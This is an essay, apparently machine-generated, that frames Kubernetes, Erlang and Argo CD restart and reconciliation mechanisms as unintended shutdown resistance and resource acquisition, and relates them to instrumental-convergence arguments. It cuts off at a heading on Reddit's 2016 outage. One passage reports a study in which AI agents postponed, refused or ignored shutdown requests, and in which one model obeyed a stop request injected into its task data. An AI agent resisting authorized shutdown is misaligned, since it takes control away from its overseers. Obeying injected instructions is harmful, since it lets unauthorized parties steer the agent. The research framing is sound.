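# Autoscaling, self-healing and redundancy in software infrastructure as unintended resource acquisition and shutdown resistance

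## How services are kept running, and what counts as resisting shutdown

Engineers use autoscaling, self-healing and redundancy to keep large software services, such as websites, payment systems and databases, running without constant human attention. Autoscaling adds computing capacity when demand rises and removes it when demand falls. Self-healing restarts or replaces parts that fail. Redundancy means running more copies than the work needs, so that a spare can take over. These techniques can have side effects. A service may start again after someone has tried to stop it, or a company may pay for machines that nobody there chose to rent. Writers on AI safety have long expected AI systems that pursue goals to behave in similar ways, by resisting shutdown and gathering resources.

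In LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* (2026), an engineer tells Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines, to run three copies of a small web server. The engineer then deletes one copy and lists them again. There are still three, including a new copy with a different name that runs the same program. In iximiuz Labs' *The reconcile loop*, a lesson built on the same exercise, the replacement appears within a second.

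### Machines, copies and health checks

A process is a running program. A server is the computer it runs on, though engineers also use the word for a program that answers requests, such as a web server. Many companies rent servers from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), usually in units called instances. TechTarget's *AWS On Demand Instances* defines an instance as a virtual server, which is a slice of a physical machine in a data center that software makes behave like a whole computer. The customer picks its processor, storage and operating system. One instance can run many processes. Interchangeable running copies of the same program are called replicas. The three web servers in the exercise are replicas, and Kubernetes wraps each one in a unit called a Pod.

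Cloud rental is metered. Under the terms in AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, a customer decides when to launch and end an instance and pays for each second it runs, with a 60-second minimum and no long-term commitment. AWS also bills disk space by the second. Renting another computer requires no purchase order or delivery date. A program with the right credentials can rent one as easily as a person can, and the charges continue until a person or a program ends the rental.

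Keeping a service running also requires a way to tell whether its parts work. A crashed process is easy to detect because it no longer exists. Huawei Cloud's *Liveness Probes* describes a harder case, in which a Java program with a memory leak makes no progress although its process is still running. Engineers catch such failures with health checks, which are small tests repeated at intervals, often web requests that the program has to answer. According to TechTarget, Kubernetes replaces a container (the package in which a program runs) if it fails a check called a "liveness" probe, but only stops sending it requests if it fails a "readiness" probe.

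### The feedback loop

The same kind of loop can restart a crashed program or rent another machine. It measures something, compares the measurement with a desired state, acts to close the gap, and repeats. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* uses a thermostat as its example. A person sets the temperature, and the thermostat measures the room and switches the heating on or off until the room matches the setting. A controller is a program that does this for software, and its desired state is a stored description, such as "three replicas".

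If *d* is the desired number of replicas and *m* the measured number, the controller acts on the difference, *e* = *d* − *m*. Deleting one web server out of three leaves *m* at 2 and *e* at 1, so the controller creates one replica. When *e* is 0 it does nothing, and when *e* is negative it removes replicas. For example, suppose an engineer creates two extra Pods by hand in Kubernetes, and their labels happen to match a *ReplicaSet* that already has its full three. The controller takes both under its management and immediately terminates them as surplus.

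In *The feedback loops behind Kubernetes*, Arslan, an engineer at the database company PlanetScale, builds such a loop from scratch as a script of about a dozen lines that manages a database on three machines. Every five seconds, the script checks each machine. It starts the database if it is not responding and enlarges the disk if it is more than 80% full. The loop itself sets no limit on the disk's size. The script also keeps no record of why a database is down, so it restarts the database whether it crashed or an administrator stopped it deliberately.

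Production systems respond in four main ways:

- Restarting runs the same program again on the same machine. The default delay in systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux computers, is a tenth of a second.
- Replacement discards the failed copy and creates a fresh one from a template, possibly on another machine.
- Failover switches work to a spare. Arslan's database has one primary copy and two replicas that follow it, and if the primary's machine dies, one of the replicas has to become the new primary.
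- Scaling changes how many copies there are. In one example from the Kubernetes documentation, an autoscaler keeps processor use near 50% by running between three and ten replicas.

### Stopping a component and stopping a service

The Pod that the engineer deleted is gone for good, but a new Pod with a different name replaced it, so the service kept running. To end the service, the engineer has to delete the Deployment, the record in which they asked for three replicas. Kubernetes then follows a chain of ownership down from that record and, as LearnKube explains, removes everything below it. Nothing comes back, because no desired state remains for a controller to restore.

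The same distinction exists on a single computer. An administrator can configure systemd to restart a program whenever it exits. If someone then kills the process directly, systemd starts it again. If the administrator runs "systemctl stop", systemd ends the process and leaves it off. In both systems, the more obvious way to stop a program doesn't keep it off, but another way does. The lesson from iximiuz Labs advises engineers whose Pods will not stay deleted to delete the owner instead of the Pod.

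### Two behaviors, defined without motives

*Shutdown resistance* here means behavior that makes an authorized stop fail, take longer or be reversed, whether or not anything intends this. *Unintended resource acquisition* means gaining or keeping computing resources that no responsible person decided the system should have. Both definitions depend on what people authorized or decided, not on the system's aims, so an investigator could apply them using only logs, bills and staff testimony.

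If the engineer who deleted the Pod wanted to clear out one faulty copy, the stop succeeded and the service replaced the copy as designed. If the engineer meant to take the web server offline, the replacement reversed an authorized stop. That counts as shutdown resistance, though a very mild case, because the effective command was available all along. A definition this broad will include trivial cases, so the degree of resistance matters, as measured by how long the service kept running, how many attempts it took to stop it, and whether any working way to stop it was available.

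An autoscaler that grows a service from three replicas to ten has not acquired unintended resources if a person chose ten as the maximum, even though nobody approved each addition. But if the owner of the web server had decided to close the service, the replacement server occupies a machine that the owner no longer wanted to use. Replacing the server can then count as both unintended resource acquisition and shutdown resistance.

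Research on AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, offers a precedent for scoring behavior separately from motive. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request partway through and had seven models respond, in 63,000 tests. A response counted as non-compliant if the agent postponed the stop, refused it or kept issuing commands for its task. A separate model labeled the reasons agents gave, but those labels could not change the score, and the researchers did not treat them as proof of motivation. Overall non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the source of the tasks. The highest rate for a single model on one source was 11.7%.

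By scoring behavior, the researchers detected much more non-compliance than they would have by looking only for explicit refusals. In an earlier set of runs, where agents had no way to verify who had sent the request, 77% of the non-compliant responses came from agents that carried on without refusing or asking for a delay. The method also counts some responses that look more like slips. On recorded sessions with real developers, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses came from agents that agreed to stop and then chose the action for postponing.

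The same experiments show why the definition of shutdown resistance includes the word "authorized". When Biyani and colleagues hid a stop request inside data that an agent read during its task, one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases. Stopping was a failure in those cases because nobody entitled to stop the agent had made the request. Much of the machinery in a cloud service likewise exists to prevent accidents and hardware faults from stopping the service.

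### The thesis about agents with goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential argument that AI systems would resist shutdown and gather resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008), he predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that the robot can't play chess when it is off, so being off is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and it will act to prevent that. It will also try to get more time, energy and matter, because such resources are useful for almost any goal.

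The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means. The instrumental convergence thesis, as stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), holds that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one such means, because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. It therefore has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence.

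Bostrom argues that a modest goal does not remove an agent's incentive to acquire resources. His example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the agent would keep going if it lost nothing by using more resources and had no better use for its time.

The thesis does not imply that an agent would defend every machine it runs on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a text on Omohundro's website, notes that losing one copy of a system matters less when many are running. Bostrom similarly writes that software agents able to duplicate themselves need not care much about any particular copy, as long as the pursuit of the goal continues. In cloud terms, such an agent would have reason to protect the service but could accept the loss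 of individual components.

Critics accept that survival and resources are useful but dispute what follows from that. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence: that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue them. Thorstad points out that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Agents with several goals may likewise reject a means that would serve only one of them.

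The argument about shutdown has the same gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in steps: self-preservation would help agents with many different goals, so such agents are likely to pursue it, so they are likely to avoid shutdown. The step from "would help" to "will pursue" requires assumptions about what else the agents value and how much they value each thing. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but suspects that it may predict little, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

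The arguments on both sides concern agents that choose actions to serve their goals. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. A controller that keeps a service at three replicas compares the number running with three and issues a command if they differ. Philosophers may disagree about whether that makes it a very simple agent, but nobody gave it the goal of surviving or growing. This leaves open whether shutdown resistance and unintended resource acquisition can arise in a system where no part has either goal.

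## Process supervisors: Erlang, Kubernetes and the limits on restarting

A supervisor is a process that starts, watches and restarts other processes. Like Arslan's database script, it can undo a deliberate stop. Engineers rely on supervisors anyway because restarting a crashed program usually works. Sometimes it doesn't, so each system's designers had to decide how often a supervisor should retry and whether it should ever stop trying.

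### Why restarting works

The classic explanation comes from *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985). Jim Gray worked at Tandem, which sold computers built to keep running through faults. He wrote that on an ordinary large computer of the time, people took a few minutes to notice a failure, and an operator spent about five more saving a record of it. Then the operating system, the database and the terminal network had to restart in turn. The outage lasted about 90 minutes, and a well-managed system had one roughly every two weeks.

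Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are transient. Reviews, tests and months of use remove most of the bugs that cause a failure every time. The remaining bugs cause failures only under a rare combination of conditions, such as full storage, a lost signal or two processes reaching the same data in the wrong order. Restarting the program from a clean state usually removes that combination. Gray called the transient bugs "Heisenbugs", because they tend to disappear when someone looks for them, and the repeatable ones "Bohrbugs".

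Gray checked this against the error logs of one program, the spooler (which queues jobs for printing), on several dozen Tandem systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. If the partner failed too, he counted the fault as a Bohrbug. Only one of 132 faults qualified, but the spooler is a single program with a long history of use, so the result is weak evidence about new software. Gray also cited a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running after 76% of failures.

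Restarting helps only if something is different the second time. Gray pointed out that running the same instructions in lockstep on two processors protects against broken hardware but not against bugs, because both processors hit the same bug. A program with a missing configuration file will likewise crash at every start. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* lists missing files and wrong settings among the common causes of repeated crashes. A supervisor that detects only the crash cannot distinguish such a fault from a transient one without trying a restart.

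Gray had another reason to favor automation. He excluded new products with recurring faults and some disk failures, which left 107 system failures. System administration, which included operators' mistakes and maintenance, accounted for 42% of them, and software for 25%. He concluded that the top priority was to build systems that configure themselves and need little from their operators. An automatic restart fits that advice because nobody has to notice the fault or approve the response.

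### Erlang: restart, then escalate

Engineers at the Swedish company Ericsson created the programming language Erlang in the 1980s for telephone exchanges. Erlang programmers divide a program into many small processes that share no memory, and they write little code to handle unexpected errors. They let a faulty process crash, and a supervisor starts a new one. The slogan for this practice is "let it crash". Supervisors can monitor other supervisors, so a large program forms a tree with the working processes at the bottom.

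Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, a chapter of the user's guide for Erlang's standard libraries, describes four restart strategies:

- *one_for_one*, the default, restarts only the process that ended.
- *one_for_all* ends all the supervisor's other processes too, then restarts the whole group. It suits processes that cannot work without one another.
- *rest_for_one* restarts the failed process and those that started after it, which may depend on it.
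- *simple_one_for_one* is a version of the first for many copies of one process, which the program adds as it runs.

The programmer also chooses which endings lead to a restart. By default a process is "permanent", which means its supervisor always restarts it, even if it finished normally. A supervisor restarts a "transient" process only after it ends abnormally, and never restarts a "temporary" one.

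Two further settings, which the guide calls MaxR and MaxT, limit the restarts. If more than MaxR restarts occur within the last MaxT seconds, the supervisor ends all its child processes and then itself. By default MaxR is 1 and MaxT is 5, so a second crash within five seconds ends the supervisor. When a supervisor ends itself, the one above it either restarts it and everything beneath it, or ends itself too. Supervisors escalate this way because restarting a larger part of the program might fix a fault that restarting one process did not.

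When supervisors are nested, their restart limits multiply. Suppose a process starts properly but always crashes at once, and each supervisor above it allows *R* restarts. The lowest supervisor starts the process *R* + 1 times, counting the first start, and then shuts down. The supervisor above restarts that supervisor *R* times, and each time the process gets another *R* + 1 starts. With *d* levels of supervisors, the process starts (*R* + 1)ᵈ times before the top supervisor shuts down, provided that all the crashes fall within each level's period. Three levels at the default limit of one restart give 2³ = 8 starts, and three levels that each allow 10 restarts give 11³ = 1,331. The user's guide uses a rougher rule, which multiplies the restart limits themselves, and calls the 100 restarts from two levels of 10 "probably excessive". It suggests allowing at most three restarts at the top level.

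Whether the top supervisor ends depends on how quickly the process crashes. If the same three levels use the default setting and the process runs for two seconds before each crash, the lowest supervisor ends after two crashes, at four seconds. The middle one records two such failures four seconds apart, within its five-second period, so it ends at eight seconds. The top supervisor therefore records a failure only every eight seconds. It never counts two within five seconds, so it never ends, and the process restarts about 43,200 times a day. The top supervisor ends only if the process crashes within 1.25 seconds of each start.

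MaxR and MaxT limit how often a supervisor can restart processes, but not the total number of restarts. The Erlang/OTP documentation warns that a supervisor that allows 10 restarts in one second can keep restarting a process up to 10 times a second until a person intervenes.

Erlang also has a proper command for stopping a supervised process, and a second command that deletes the process from the supervisor's list. But if the process was on the list that the programmer originally wrote, the deletion lasts only until the supervisor restarts, when it reads the original list again and starts the process. An administrator could therefore stop a process correctly and find it running days later because something unrelated crashed. This is a small case of shutdown resistance, and it happens because the supervisor keeps the record of the stop only in memory.

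### systemd: a limit with nobody above

On most Linux computers, systemd does a similar job for whole programs. By default it allows five starts within 10 seconds. If a program exceeds that, systemd marks it as failed and stops restarting it automatically, although an administrator can start it again. With the default delay of a tenth of a second between restarts, a program that crashes immediately uses up its five starts in about half a second.

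Systemd has no supervisor above it to try a larger restart, though an administrator can set it to reboot the computer when a program reaches the restart limit. As in Erlang, a program that restarts slowly enough never reaches the limit. Many administrators lengthen the delay between restarts to reduce the load from a failing program, but this can disable the limit. With a five-second delay, the program can never start more than five times in 10 seconds, so systemd will keep restarting it for as long as the computer runs.

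### Kubernetes: longer waits and no last attempt

Kubernetes keeps restarting a failing container indefinitely, but with longer waits between attempts. When a container exits, the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each machine, restarts it immediately. If it fails again, the kubelet waits 10 seconds before the next attempt, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, and then 300 seconds before every later one. Engineers call these growing waits backoff, and the status display shows "CrashLoopBackOff". Once a container has run for 10 minutes without problems, the sequence of waits starts over.

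The first five waits total 310 seconds, so a program that crashes immediately reaches the longest wait after a little over five minutes. Kubernetes then tries to restart it about 288 times a day. Kubernetes' *KEP-4603* (2024), a proposal to change these waits, describes the present pattern as continuing "until the heat death of the universe". A sample status display in Kubernetes' documentation shows a Pod with 200 restarts in two days and nine hours.

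Engineers usually run long-running services in Kubernetes through a Deployment, which accepts only the restart policy "Always". A program in a Deployment cannot take itself out of service by exiting, even successfully, because the kubelet will start it again. Kubernetes does limit retries for Jobs, which are tasks with an end, such as processing a batch of files. If a Job's owner allows three retries, for example, the Job fails when the third retry fails.

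Endless retries are justified because they let servers recover from a long outage without human help. If a database is down for six hours, every web server that depends on it may crash repeatedly. Kubernetes will have those servers running again within about five minutes of the database's return, even if nobody is watching. At the default settings, systemd would have stopped restarting a fast-crashing server within a second, and a person would have had to start it.

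Kubernetes's repeated restarts can also bring back a service that someone meant to stop. Suppose an administrator takes a service offline by revoking its database password. The program can't log in, so it crashes and its users lose access. But the Pod keeps its reserved share of a machine, and Kubernetes keeps restarting the program. If a colleague restores the password a month later for some other purpose, the service comes back within minutes. Deleting the Deployment would have prevented this and freed the reserved capacity, but the administrator might not have known to do so.

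A restart limit inside the program also doesn't help much if Kubernetes is running the program. When an Erlang program reaches its top supervisor's restart limit and exits, the kubelet restarts the container, and the new supervisors count restarts from zero.

According to the Kubernetes project, these waits are meant to keep a misbehaving container from taking up so much of the kubelet's time that everything else on the machine suffers. They were never meant to stop a service, and early contributors said the design had no purpose beyond slowing such containers down. Doubling the wait suits a supervisor that can't determine the cause of a crash, because a transient fault delays the container by only a few seconds and a permanent one soon makes little work for the kubelet.

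### Why users wanted faster restarts

Many users found even this limit too strict. A request to change it received more than 250 positive reactions and became one of the five most popular open requests in the Kubernetes project. Kubernetes' *KEP-5593* (2025), a companion proposal, counts 22 commenters who wanted constant or instant restarts after successful exits, and 19 who wanted earlier restart attempts after a crash.

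Some users run game servers that exit deliberately after each session so that the next one starts clean, but Kubernetes delays their restart as if they had crashed. In AI training, many Pods work on one job, and the failure of one can hold up the rest. A network fault lasting several minutes can raise the restart delay to its maximum, so the job may stay idle for up to five minutes after the network recovers. Other users had trouble with "sidecars", helper containers that handle networking or logs for a main program. If a sidecar runs out of memory, a healthy main program may be useless until the sidecar restarts.

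*A Tale of Two KEPs*, a conference talk (Li, 2026), lists three workarounds that users adopted without waiting for an official change. Some wrapped their program in a short script that restarts it in an endless loop, so Kubernetes never registers a crash. Others wrote tools that find and remove failing Pods, because a replacement Pod starts with no waiting time. A third group modified the Kubernetes source code.

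The developers eventually split the change into two proposals. KEP-4603 shortens the waits throughout a cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages. KEP-5593 lets an administrator set the longest wait on a particular machine, from one second to 300. Kubernetes (2026) released version 1.37 on August 26, and the table shows the status it lists for each proposal in that version. The last column assumes a program that crashes as soon as it starts.

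| Setting | First wait | Longest wait | Status | Attempts a day at the longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 seconds | 300 seconds | In force | 288 |
| KEP-4603 | 1 second | 60 seconds | Alpha, off by default | 1,440 |
| KEP-5593 at its fastest | 1 second | 1 second | Beta, available by default, but an administrator must choose the value | Up to 86,400 |

The last figure is an upper limit, because the kubelet's checking cycles take between one and 10 seconds. In manual tests, the developers ran 110 Pods, the default maximum, on one machine, all crashing and restarting without delay. According to Kubernetes, the kubelet used twice as much processor time and requests to the cluster's central server rose as much as thirtyfold, but the server kept responding. The developers still list a worst case in which Pods that will never recover restart almost instantly and bring down a machine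 or the whole cluster. They want tests of more extreme conditions before they make the feature permanent.

They also argued about who should control the setting. An early version let the owner of each Pod choose a "Rapid" restart policy. The community judged this too risky because a Pod's owner may be unable to see the load on a shared machine. Under KEP-5593, only someone with permission to configure a machine can shorten the waits between restarts on it.

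These users wanted training runs to waste less time and game sessions to begin promptly. None of them asked for software that is hard to stop. But the kubelet restarts a program whether it crashed or someone killed it, so shortening the wait after a crash also shortens the wait after a kill. Ordinary commercial pressure can therefore unintentionally make a system more persistent.

### Crash-only software

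Restarting is safe only if the program can survive a sudden stop. To run faster, many programs hold recent changes in memory and write them to disk later, so a crash can lose data. A person who wants to stop such a program without losing data has to request a shutdown and wait for it to finish saving.

Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed removing the orderly shutdown. They argued that crashes are unavoidable, so every program needs a way to recover from one, and a second way of stopping then only adds code and bugs. They summarized the design as "stop=crash" and "start=recover". In a casual comparison on three systems, crashing and restarting was also faster than a clean reboot. It took 48 seconds instead of 61 on Windows XP, and 75 seconds instead of 104 on the Linux system RedHat 8.

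The design makes several demands. A component must keep all important data in a separate store that can itself survive a crash. It must put a time limit on every request to another component, in case the other one has just died. Most requests must be safe to repeat, so that a restarted component can pick up where the old one left off. In return, the recovery code runs at every start. In most software it runs only in emergencies and is correspondingly unreliable. (Netflix later took the idea of rehearsal further by killing its own working servers on purpose.)

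Candea and Fox reported that their first prototype completed 78% more client requests than an ordinary version when both suffered faults. They expected some loss of speed and limited the proposal to internet services that run inside one data center and handle many short tasks. Long calculations fit the scheme less easily, because a crash can destroy hours of work unless the program saves its progress.

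Similar requirements have since appeared in mainstream tools. Google's *In-place pod restarts* (2026) describes a Kubernetes feature that restarts all the containers in a Pod without moving it to another machine, partly so that AI training jobs can keep their processors and resume sooner. The feature ends the containers almost immediately and skips their usual cleanup steps, so Google tells developers that their programs must cope with sudden exits.

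Candea and Fox put a crash-only component's off switch entirely outside the component, which is the design's most useful feature for anyone trying to stop one. The switch might be an operating system command that kills the process, or a way to turn off the virtual machine it runs on. It runs none of the component's own code, so it works even if that code is faulty. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, a crash-only component has no part in the decision to stop it, and its owner loses little by stopping it.

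Other supervisors give the component some influence over its own shutdown. Kubernetes sends a request to stop, allows 30 seconds by default, and then ends the program by force. An Erlang supervisor typically allows a worker process five seconds, but a programmer can set the limit to infinity. The Erlang/OTP documentation advises caution with that setting, because the whole supervision tree then can't shut down until that process finishes its cleanup. A bug in the cleanup code could block an authorized stop indefinitely.

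Candea and Fox applied the same thinking to resources. In their design, a component leases memory, processor time and stored data instead of owning them permanently, and the system takes back a resource if its lease isn't renewed. They ruled out indefinite leases. A program that hangs therefore loses its processor time automatically, whereas cloud rentals don't expire this way.

All this makes the parts of a system easier to stop and the service as a whole more durable. A recovery program can restart a component without confirming that it has failed, because an unnecessary restart does almost no harm. Stopping the service still requires stopping whatever restarts its components. Erlang makes this fairly simple, because a supervisor told to shut down first terminates its children, in reverse order of starting.

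An external switch must also confirm that the program has actually stopped. Forced deletion in Kubernetes erases the record of a Pod immediately, without waiting for confirmation from the machine running it. Kubernetes warns that the program may then continue to run indefinitely, even though the Pod no longer appears in any list.

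## Kubernetes controllers and the 2016 Reddit outage: when a stop is undone

The kubelet restarts failed containers inside a Pod, but if someone deletes the Pod, a controller elsewhere in the cluster has to create the replacement. Other controllers maintain some of the records this controller works from, so something deleted at one level may return within seconds. In August 2016, a similar arrangement at the discussion site Reddit restarted a program that staff had switched off, and the program then terminated about a third of the site's servers.

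### What each deletion does

Suppose an engineer creates a Deployment that specifies three web servers. The Deployment controller creates a ReplicaSet, a lower-level record that mainly contains the number of Pods to run, a template for making new ones, and a selector (a rule for recognizing Pods by their labels). The ReplicaSet controller then creates three Pods and records in each one that the ReplicaSet owns it.

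If the engineer deletes one Pod, the ReplicaSet controller creates another from its template. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a ReplicaSet replaces Pods that end "for any reason", including machine failure or planned maintenance. The old Pod may still be shutting down when the new one starts, so an attempt to stop one of three web servers can briefly leave four running.

If the engineer deletes the ReplicaSet, Kubernetes deletes its Pods too. The Deployment controller then finds no ReplicaSet that matches its template and creates one, which leads to three new Pods. The service may go down briefly, but it comes back. To the engineer, the command can seem to have done nothing, because the new ReplicaSet normally has the same name as the old one. Kubernetes forms the name from the Deployment's name and a code computed from the template. Only the age in the listing shows that the ReplicaSet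 is new. Kubernetes' *Deployments* advises against managing a ReplicaSet that a Deployment owns.

Kubernetes does not restart the web servers after the Deployment is deleted, because no other record specifies that they should run. According to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, the central server removes the Deployment immediately, and a cleanup program then deletes its dependents.

A Pod's failure and its authorized deletion both leave two Pods when the record specifies three, so the controller has to treat them the same way. Only a change to the desired count can produce a different response. The engineer can make that change without deleting anything by setting the Deployment's count to zero, which stops the service but keeps its description for a later restart. Another user recommended this when Pratyush (2025) asked for help on a Microsoft forum in *After delete pod, multiple pods create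 automatically*.

### Programs that "keep spawning"

Users have asked about this behavior for years. In April 2017, a user reported in *kubernetes keeps spawning pods after deletion* (user416983, 2017) that they had deleted a Deployment and a ReplicaSet, but a new Pod still appeared whenever they deleted one. The highest-rated answer was that this was "working as intended" and that the user should delete the Deployment, which the user had already reported doing. Another person advised deleting the ReplicaSet, but a Deployment that still exists will recreate it.

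The same question appeared on a Kubernetes mailing list, as *Kubernetes keeps spawning Pods after deletion* (tor...@gmail.com, 2017). A list member, Rodrigo Campos, asked how the user had deleted the Deployment. The user couldn't remember whether they had used a typed command or the web dashboard, and the command they quoted from memory misspelled the Deployment's name. Campos suspected the dashboard, because the typed command also removed the ReplicaSet and the dashboard might not have. Documentation from about that time partly supports him. For many controllers, Kubernetes then left the dependents running by default when someone deleted the owner. A ReplicaSet that outlasted its Deployment would have kept replacing Pods. However, the user had reported deleting one ReplicaSet, and nobody in the thread confirmed the cause.

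Kubernetes has since changed the default, so deleting an owner now deletes its dependents unless the user asks to keep them. But the Deployment is no longer always the top record. Many companies install operators, which are controllers that each manage one kind of application from a record of its own. In *kubernetes deployments replicasets are recreated after deletion*, the user johnb928 deleted a Deployment in 2020 and found a new one seven seconds later. An operator had created it from a record of the type "Kibana", named after a program for displaying data. The user had missed that record because the command "kubectl get all" did not list it. Once the user deleted the Kibana record, the Deployment was no longer recreated.

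*Can't delete kogito deployment* (Apthorp, 2023) describes a similar problem with Kogito, a tool for automating business decisions. The delete command reported success, but a new Deployment appeared. Daniele Zonca, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, explained that a higher-level record still specified that the application should run, and suggested deleting the application with Kogito's own command-line tool. Apthorp had stopped using that tool because Kogito's documentation recommended another method for his type of cluster. Six days after first asking, he confirmed that the tool could delete applications on his cluster even though it could not create them there.

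Operators can themselves have managers. In Red Hat's support article *Operators get recreated after deletion in RHOCP 4*, a customer deletes an operator's record and the program that manages operators immediately recreates it. An answer to Xela (2022), in *kubernetes deployment and replicaset keep reappearing*, advises users to look for a Deployment or similar record if Pods return, and for a deployment tool if the Deployment returns. A reader who tried this in 2023 still couldn't delete his Deployments until he found an automated delivery pipeline that was reinstalling them.

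People post such questions only when they are stuck, so the posts can't be used to estimate how often deletions fail in this way. They do show that resistance can take effort to overcome even when a working stop exists. The users had permission to delete the services, and the software accepted their commands, but they didn't know which record to change.

### Taking over Pods that nobody owns

A ReplicaSet takes over any Pod that matches its selector and has no controller as its owner, even if it did not create the Pod. If it already has its full number of Pods, it terminates the new one, but Pods that existed before the ReplicaSet count toward that number. In an example from Kubernetes, a user creates two Pods that run small "hello" programs, then a ReplicaSet configured to run three copies of a guestbook website. The labels match, so the ReplicaSet takes over both Pods and creates only one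 of its own. The listing shows three Pods as requested, but only one runs the guestbook.

If nobody meant the ReplicaSet to have the "hello" Pods, this is a modest case of unintended resource acquisition. Deleting a "hello" Pod before the takeover would have ended it permanently, but afterwards the controller replaces it with a guestbook Pod, which runs a different program. Deleting the ReplicaSet would by default also delete the remaining "hello" Pod, even though somebody else created it for a different purpose.

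Ownership records limit such takeovers. *ControllerRef proposal* (gmarek and enisoc, 2017) described controllers competing for Pods because their selectors overlapped. This could move Pods back and forth, make operations hang and destabilize the cluster's central server. The proposal was to record a single controlling owner on each Pod, which other controllers would respect. The developers rejected keeping this information only in a controller's memory, because a crash could then cause a mass reshuffling of Pods. A crash can also erase an Erlang supervisor's record of a deliberate stop. Kubernetes still allows users to create overlapping selectors, though it advises against them.

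Engineers can also release a Pod from a ReplicaSet by changing the Pod's label so that it no longer matches. The ReplicaSet then stops managing that Pod and creates a replacement. This helps when someone wants to examine a faulty Pod without sending it more user traffic. But the faulty Pod keeps running and no ReplicaSet will remove it, so the cluster now holds four Pods instead of three.

### Restoring configuration from a stored copy

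Many companies keep the description of their whole system in Git, a program that stores every version of a set of text files. A tool compares the cluster with those files and changes the cluster to match them. Engineers like this practice, called GitOps, because they can review every change, see who made it and rebuild the system from the files. The files also add another desired state, which takes precedence over the one in the Deployment.

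Argo CD is a widely used tool of this kind. Its *Automated Sync Policy* describes a "self-heal" setting, which is off by default. With self-heal on, Argo CD reverses changes made directly in the cluster, by default after five seconds. If an engineer then deletes a Deployment by the method that works in plain Kubernetes, Argo CD recreates it from Git.

Deleting the description from Git isn't enough either, unless someone has enabled pruning. By default, Argo CD leaves a program running after its description disappears, as a precaution against mistakes. With self-heal on and pruning off, the engineer has to remove the description from Git first and then delete the Deployment from the cluster. If the engineer deletes the Deployment first, Argo CD restores it before the engineer reaches Git, and removing the description afterwards leaves the restored copy running. There are good reasons for both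 settings, but together they make it easier to bring a service back by accident than to remove one.

Turning off the restoration can fail in the same way. Companies with many applications often generate their Argo CD settings from a shared record called an ApplicationSet. Switching off automatic synchronization in one of these applications' own settings has no effect, so engineers have to change the ApplicationSet instead.

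A related tool, argocd-agent, keeps the authoritative records for many clusters on a central cluster. *Managed mode*, a page in its documentation, describes a mode in which the software classes a deletion made directly on another cluster as "unauthorized" and recreates the deleted record. This classification depends on where the deletion was made, so the software would also reverse a deletion by an administrator who had full authority to close the service but used the wrong cluster. The designers allowed for the possibility that someone had a reason for the deletion. In some cases Argo CD removes the running programs before the agent restores their record, and by default the programs then stay down so that administrators can investigate.

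Scheduled shutdowns are a clear test of self-heal because nobody can mistake them for faults. *The Argo CD Ownership Conflict* describes using kube-green to switch off programs outside working hours. At 20:00, kube-green set a Deployment's replica count to zero. By 20:00:05, Argo CD had restored the count from Git. Neither tool reported an error, and kube-green's records still listed the programs as asleep. The article's sample schedule stops programs from 20:00 to 07:00, so an unnoticed conflict would keep them running for 11 unwanted hours each working night. This is both shutdown resistance and unintended resource acquisition, since the restored programs use resources that the owner scheduled the stop to save.

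The article compares five remedies. Most of them restrict Argo CD, for example by blocking its changes at night or by making it ignore replica counts that kube-green has set. The most thorough one calculates the desired state from both the Git files and the clock, so that zero replicas is the correct number at night. Argo CD then enforces the shutdown, and would stop the program again if anyone started it at 22:00. This remedy takes more work. Argo CD also reuses its calculated configuration for up to a day by default, so it would miss the change at 20:00 unless something forced it to recalculate.

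*When Kubernetes controllers fight over replicas* (2026) describes another engineer's service, which switched off and on about every six minutes. An autoscaler reduced the idle service to zero replicas to save money, and Argo CD restored the one replica listed in Git. The logs looked like repeated crashes, but Kubernetes showed a restart count of zero and a new Pod name each time, so the cluster was deleting and replacing Pods. The team had already written a rule in Git telling Argo CD to ignore the replica count. The rule had never taken effect because it was part of Argo CD's own settings, which an engineer had installed by hand and nothing kept in sync with Git. The team applied the rule and added a parent application to keep those settings matched to Git. They also raised the minimum to one replica because the service was about to open to the public.

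Automatic restoration can also reduce capacity. Red Hat's *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4* describes an autoscaler that keeps raising a service to two replicas while Argo CD keeps cutting it back to one. Argo CD moves the count toward the number in Git, whether that means starting or stopping programs.

### How Reddit's autoscaler came back on

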